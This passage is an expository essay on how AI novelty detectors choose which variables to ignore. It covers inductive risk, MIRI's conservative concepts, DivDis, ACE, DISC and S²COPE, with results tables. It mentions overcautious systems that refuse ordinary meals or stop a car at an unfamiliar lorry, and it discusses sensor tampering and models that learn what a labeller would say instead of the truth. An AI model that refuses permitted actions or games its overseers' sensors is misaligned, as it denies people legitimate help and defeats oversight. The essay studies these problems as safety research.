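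*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) argues that how much each type of error matters depends more on ethical, political and social judgment than on any epistemic criterion. That is plausible for scans and portraits but not for jet mass. Amram and colleagues note that no test can detect every possible deviation from known physics, and recommend relying on physically motivated assumptions. Those assumptions reflect beliefs about where new particles might be found and have little to do with who would be harmed by a mistake.

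### Is the choice merely technical?

One objection to the argument, that choosing nuisance variables is a technical matter once somebody has set a goal, holds only if the goal specifies how to weigh the possible outcomes against each other. If a hospital decides that a misdiagnosis is 30 times as bad as an extra reading, its engineers can work out the rest without making a value judgment, because the hospital has already made it. A goal such as "diagnose pneumonia as well as possible with the available staff" is compatible with both accepting and flagging the children's scans, so the engineers would still have to make that judgment.

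In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) give a more general version of this reply to a critic who defended value-free science. They argue that scientific enquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

The objection is stronger where a rough goal is enough. Suppose one doctor thinks a misdiagnosis is 20 times as bad as an extra reading and another thinks it is 500 times as bad. Both values are above 12.5, so both doctors would flag the scans. Similarly, anyone who searches for new particles by looking for bumps in a mass distribution has reason to prevent the filter from creating false bumps. In such cases, people can agree on a nuisance variable without settling their differences about values.

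Another objection is that the argument would make even reading a thermometer a value judgment, because every measurement ignores something and can be wrong. The reasoning certainly applies well beyond novelty detection. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to a competition in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could encourage policies based on unreliable algorithms. If the reasoning applies to all measurement, calling the choice of nuisance variables a value judgment is not very informative.

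But the argument matters much more in some cases than in others. A thermometer should give the same reading however harmful a mistake would be, and a parent and a surgeon can each decide how to act on it. In the hospital example, a plausible change in how much harm each kind of mistake does reverses the choice, and if the features no longer contain age, the hospital cannot undo the developers' decision by changing a threshold. A choice of nuisance variable therefore deserves the most scrutiny when reasonable people with different priorities would choose differently and users cannot reverse the developers' choice.

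Douglas also limits the argument, saying that values outside science matter little where the chance of error is negligible or where a mistake would affect nothing beyond the field. Her example of the second case is research into the coherence of atom beams.

### How much of the strong version survives?

The argument supports a conditional form of the strong version. When the evidence leaves several reasonable places to draw the line, and each avoids some errors only by allowing others, nobody can justify choosing one without saying how much the different errors matter. This applies to the child's scan and the portraits, and also to the physicists' choice of λ if "values" includes the aims of science.

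The line between nuisance variables and other variables does not always express somebody's moral values. Physicists remove jet mass to make their inferences reliable, and developers who inherit a dataset's labels may not have considered anyone's interests. The choice also doesn't depend on values when one line is better regardless of how harmful each kind of error is, as when the model is at least as accurate on children as the radiologist.

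Drawing the line requires facts as well as values. Douglas insists that values have only an indirect role inside science, helping to decide how much risk of error is acceptable, and that wanting something to be true is never evidence for it. A shortage of radiologists gives a hospital a reason to tolerate more of the model's mistakes on children, but it is not evidence that the model makes fewer.

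## What should a cautious system do when the line is uncertain?

If a detector treats the wrong variable as a nuisance, it may fail to flag something harmful. A system that acts may also create the harmful cases itself. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a system whose concept of a screwdriver ignores size may make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper.

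### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that advanced AI systems should learn conservative concepts, which are categories drawn tightly enough around their examples to leave out atypical cases. Suppose a system has scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates them may also accept atypical cases, such as tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the scans, so the system could never make a new one. A conservative concept lies between these two rules.

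*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates this with numbers. It presents the account of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors. Someone has in mind a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. All the rules in the table fit these examples.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 |
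| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

Yudkowsky calls the second rule simple and conservative, the third slightly more complicated and more conservative, and the fourth conservative but not simple.

One comment on the article suggests that a conservative concept is just a simple classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, perhaps 100 times the penalty for false negatives. But "odd numbers" produces no false positives on the seven examples, so the penalty never applies to it. The penalty works only if the training data includes the cases to avoid, and Yudkowsky worries that the data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed.

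Yudkowsky's main example is a system that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos as positive examples and five other things as negative examples. Its concept of a burrito must allow a sixth that isn't molecularly identical to the first five, but exclude one containing botulinum toxin, even though none of the negative examples contained any. Developers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum to the negative examples, but the system might still accept one poisoned with ricin. If they added ricin too, it might accept one containing radioactive iodine. He hopes that a conservative concept would exclude all three because the five good burritos contained none of them.

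Harmless changes can be missing from the examples too. Suppose all five burritos were on white plates, and the system now considers serving one on a blue plate. The blue plate and the toxin are both absent from the training data, so how the system responds to each depends on which variables count as relevant to the concept.

| Relevant variables | Burrito on a blue plate | Burrito with a trace of toxin |
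|---|---|---|
| Neither | Accepted | Accepted, and someone is poisoned |
| Plate colour | Refused | Accepted, and someone is poisoned |
| Ingredients | Accepted | Refused |
| Both | Refused | Refused |

A system that ignores too many differences will let poison through, and one that ignores too few will refuse an ordinary meal because it came on a blue plate. The size of a difference doesn't show whether it matters, since a lethal dose of botulinum toxin weighs far less than a milligram and a plate weighs hundreds of grams. Yudkowsky points out that two burritos can also produce identical images when only one is poisonous, so a detector given only photographs would miss the toxin even though it would flag the blue plate. He therefore wants the concept to cover the objects that cause the images.

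Taylor and colleagues mention a similar problem with screwdrivers. A system required to make screwdrivers indistinguishable from its training examples couldn't make any if it lacked the exact shades of paint used on those examples. They acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts are a natural kind.

The argument for caution is that wrongly accepting something can do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same research programme, accepts that a conservative system may reject some good sandwiches, because accepting a toxic one is riskier. This is the same kind of weighing as in the hospital example, and it is easy for sandwiches. But refusing to act can also be dangerous, as when a self-driving car stops on a motorway whenever it sees an unfamiliar lorry.

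### What happens if a system ignores nothing?

A system could try to avoid choosing nuisance variables by treating every feature as relevant. Suppose it monitors k independent features of each input, and each feature is unusual in 5% of ordinary inputs. The probability that it flags an ordinary input is

1 − 0.95^k

| Features treated as relevant | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
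| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

With 14 features, the system flags more than half of all ordinary inputs. The formula overestimates this share if the same inputs tend to be unusual in several ways at once, but a picture or a meal has far more than 14 features.

Developers could raise the threshold for each feature to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%. With 100 features, each one could then trigger an alarm on only about 0.05% of ordinary inputs. If the features follow normal distributions, the threshold rises from about 2 standard deviations to about 3.5. A system that monitored only the level of toxin would flag a level 3 standard deviations above average, but one that also monitored 99 other features would accept it. Treating harmless variables as relevant can therefore make a system miss harmful changes as well as raise false alarms.

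### Asking a person when classifiers disagree

A system could keep several rules that fit the training data and ask a person when the rules disagree, instead of deciding in advance which features matter. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that a system flag unusual steps in its plans, such as building a burrito with a nanomachine, for the user to check. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive.

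A system that uses KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning answers only when all the plausible rules agree. Suppose that 20 features of a burrito might each matter or not, and that a burrito is acceptable if none of the features that matter has changed. There are then 2²⁰ possible rules, about a million. If the system can ask about burritos that each differ from the examples in a single feature, 20 answers are enough to identify the correct rule. A system that instead treats all 20 features as relevant would keep flagging 64% of ordinary burritos.

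This calculation assumes that the correct rule is among the million and that one answer about a blue plate covers every other unusual plate. Taylor and colleagues note that the guarantees require one of the rules to be correct, and that efficient KWIK methods were known only for simple sets of rules.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their method, DivDis, is meant for cases like the cows and camels when every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand, so an animal classifier and a background classifier both label every training image correctly. The two classifiers disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert, and a person can say which answer is correct.

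Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to rely on the same easy feature, so DivDis trains two classifiers to differ. It needs labelled training pictures and a second, unlabelled set that includes combinations such as cows on sand. Training minimises

classification loss + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × label imbalance

The first term makes both classifiers fit the labelled pictures. The second is the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how well one classifier's answers can be predicted from the other's. If cows and camels appear equally often on grass and sand, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. Two background classifiers always agree, so they have one bit of mutual information. Two classifiers that always give opposite answers also have one bit, so the method penalises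 a classifier that reverses the other's answers. The third term stops a classifier from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

DivDis then asks for the labels of the pictures on which the classifiers differ most, and keeps the more accurate classifier. Lee, Yao and Finn tested it on a version of Waterbirds in which every training waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Asking for labels to choose between the independent networks raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because both relied on the background. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two other methods with 128.

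The unlabelled pictures strongly influence what the method finds. Lee, Yao and Finn say these pictures can be seen as specifying "the directions of functional variation that are most important to us". Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the nuisance agreed with the correct label in the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when they agreed half the time, while a related method, D-BAT, worked best when they never agreed. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other rates of agreement. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement. They also point out that if none of the classifiers has learned the right rule, no answer from a person can recover it.

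### Concept extrapolation

The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term concept extrapolation for the broader problem of extending a concept sensibly beyond the situations in which a system learned it. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Armstrong's introduction to his *concept extrapolation key posts* describes the skill as "necessary and almost sufficient" for aligning AI systems with human values, a much stronger claim than the experiments so far could establish.

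*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which developers specify a minimum share of the unlabelled inputs on which the two classifiers should disagree, without requiring their answers to be independent. With 1,000 pictures and a minimum of 10%, ACE finds the 50 pictures for which the first classifier most strongly favours "landbird" and the second "waterbird", and the 50 for which the reverse is true. Training makes the classifiers more confident in these disagreements and leaves their answers to the other 900 alone.

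The table shows results on the standard Waterbirds data, in which a few training birds appear against the less common background. The last column shows how well one of the two classifiers identified the background, which indicates whether the method found the nuisance.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Bird, worst combination | Background, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
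| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, minimum disagreement 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, minimum disagreement 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE's advantage over DivDis on the worst combination is small compared with the variation between runs, but ACE separated the background much more clearly. Lowering the assumed minimum from 50% to 10% removed most of the benefit for the worst combination. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the minimum from unlabelled data, but they call its cut-off somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that classifiers may learn to disagree about unrelated features.

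ACE has also been tested on a task in which the sensors that report a good outcome may have been tampered with. One classifier learns whether the sensors report a good outcome, and the other is meant to learn whether the outcome really is good. If the two disagree, the second should output "no", which makes "good outcome" a conservative concept. In a simulation of guarding a diamond, ACE's AUROC was within one percentage point of the best existing method's, without using any untrusted sensor readings.

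Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a model without labels for the task itself. The tests used models from 2024 and political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the models were prompted about accuracy, nearly every method produced answers that matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The one exception combined many classifiers, but such combinations helped only partially across the whole study.

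Another of their tests resembles the burrito problem. The methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. No method that learned from this data exceeded an AUROC of 75%. A classifier trained only on labelled examples of a much easier task reached 87% with the larger model and 67% with the smaller one.

### Does the person know the answer?

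Even if a system asks the right question, the answer may be wrong. Someone who looks at the poisoned burrito will probably say it is fine, and the system will then discard the rule that would have excluded it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a subtler problem. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty without making a mistake. A model trained on these labels may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two rules differ only on faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so asking the engineer cannot distinguish between them.

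Other methods decide when to ask by measuring distance. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), a system may copy what a mentor did in a similar situation, and it asks for help when no earlier situation is close enough. The method assumes that an action that was safe for one input is probably safe for a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) states a version of this assumption as

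|μ(s) − μ(s, a′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here μ(s) measures how well the mentor would do in situation s, and μ(s, a′) measures how well the system would do there by copying the mentor's action from situation s′. L is a constant. If μ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, L is 0.02, and the distance is 3, copying the action adds at most 6 percentage points of risk.

If the system's description of a burrito leaves out toxins, the distance between a poisoned burrito and a safe one may be zero. The formula then implies that serving the poisoned one is as safe as whatever the mentor would do with it. That is false if the mentor would throw it away, but the system has no reason to ask the mentor. The 2025 paper discusses how the encoding affects similarity, using the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on X-rays. The spots probably carry similar cancer risks, but a more nuanced encoding could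 treat them as dissimilar.

### Reporting what is unusual

A system could also report what is unusual about an input instead of giving a single novelty score. A cook could then dismiss a warning about an unfamiliar plate and act on one about an unfamiliar substance.

Jaziri and colleagues proved that a single score cannot always distinguish different shifts, and developed a method called DISC to tell them apart. DISC adds several levels of noise to a picture, and a diffusion model trained on familiar pictures tries to remove the noise at each level. DISC compares the noisy and restored pictures using several measures, including differences in pixels, structure, texture and spatial frequency. With ten noise levels and six measures, for example, it would describe each picture with 60 numbers.

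They trained a small network to identify the type of shift from these numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the shifts were horizontal flips, blacked-out pixels, butterflies, handwritten digits and pictures altered to fool a classifier. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the shifts were CIFAR-10 pictures, handwritten digits and three variants of ImageNet. The table shows how often the network identified the type correctly.

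| Information given to the network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single novelty score | 52.9% | 23.5% |
| All the existing scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, combining existing scores worked almost as well as DISC, so DISC's advantage there came mostly from using several numbers. On ImageNet, DISC was much better than the combined scores, but it still got the type wrong for more than a third of the pictures.

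These results required labelled examples of every type of shift. When an algorithm grouped the pictures without labels, accuracy fell to 51.2% on CIFAR-10 and 47.8% on ImageNet. DISC also identifies broad families of shift rather than individual variables, so it might match a picture to the butterflies without identifying whether the wings or the background were unusual. Jaziri and colleagues say developers should choose the measures to suit the shifts that matter in their application. The report will leave out any variable that none of the measures responds to.

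Separate reports reduce the number of alarms when users can turn off the ones they don't need, which amounts to choosing the nuisance variables themselves. If every report stays on, a system that monitors 20 independent features, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will still produce at least one report for 64% of ordinary inputs.

### Reviewing the list of ignored variables

Developers can also write down which variables a system should ignore, and why, so that other people can challenge the list. For the burrito system, they might list plate colour on the grounds that it doesn't affect food safety. A reviewer who knows about ceramics could object that some coloured glazes contain lead, which can leach into food. The developers could then keep ignoring colour but check what the plates are made of.

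Even when developers list the variables they want a system to ignore, the system may rely on them. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a method that can help find such cases by producing readable names for the features in a set of images. The researchers applied it to nearly 30,000 pictures of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches appeared mainly beside benign lesions. A classifier could therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Without prior information about the patches, the method produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

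The researchers used these descriptions to find and remove pictures with patches. The filter found 83.4% of them, and 95.5% of the pictures it selected did contain a patch. For every 1,000 pictures with patches, it would therefore miss 166 and wrongly remove about 39 pictures without patches. Naming this nuisance made it possible to reduce its influence, but most of that influence remained. When the researchers inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly, it mislabelled 74.9% of them before the filtering and 59.9% after retraining on the filtered pictures.

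The researchers also used labels showing which pictures had patches when they chose which descriptions to filter on. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer without those labels would have picked the right descriptions from the list.

*S²COPE* generates its own descriptions, while *Discover and Cure* (2023) searches for misleading features in a prepared bank of concepts. *Discover and Cure* acknowledges that the bank may be biased, and the search cannot find a concept that the bank lacks. Any written list has the same limitations. Reviewers can question the entry for plate colour, but if nobody thought of botulinum toxin, the system may ignore it and reviewers will have no entry to question.
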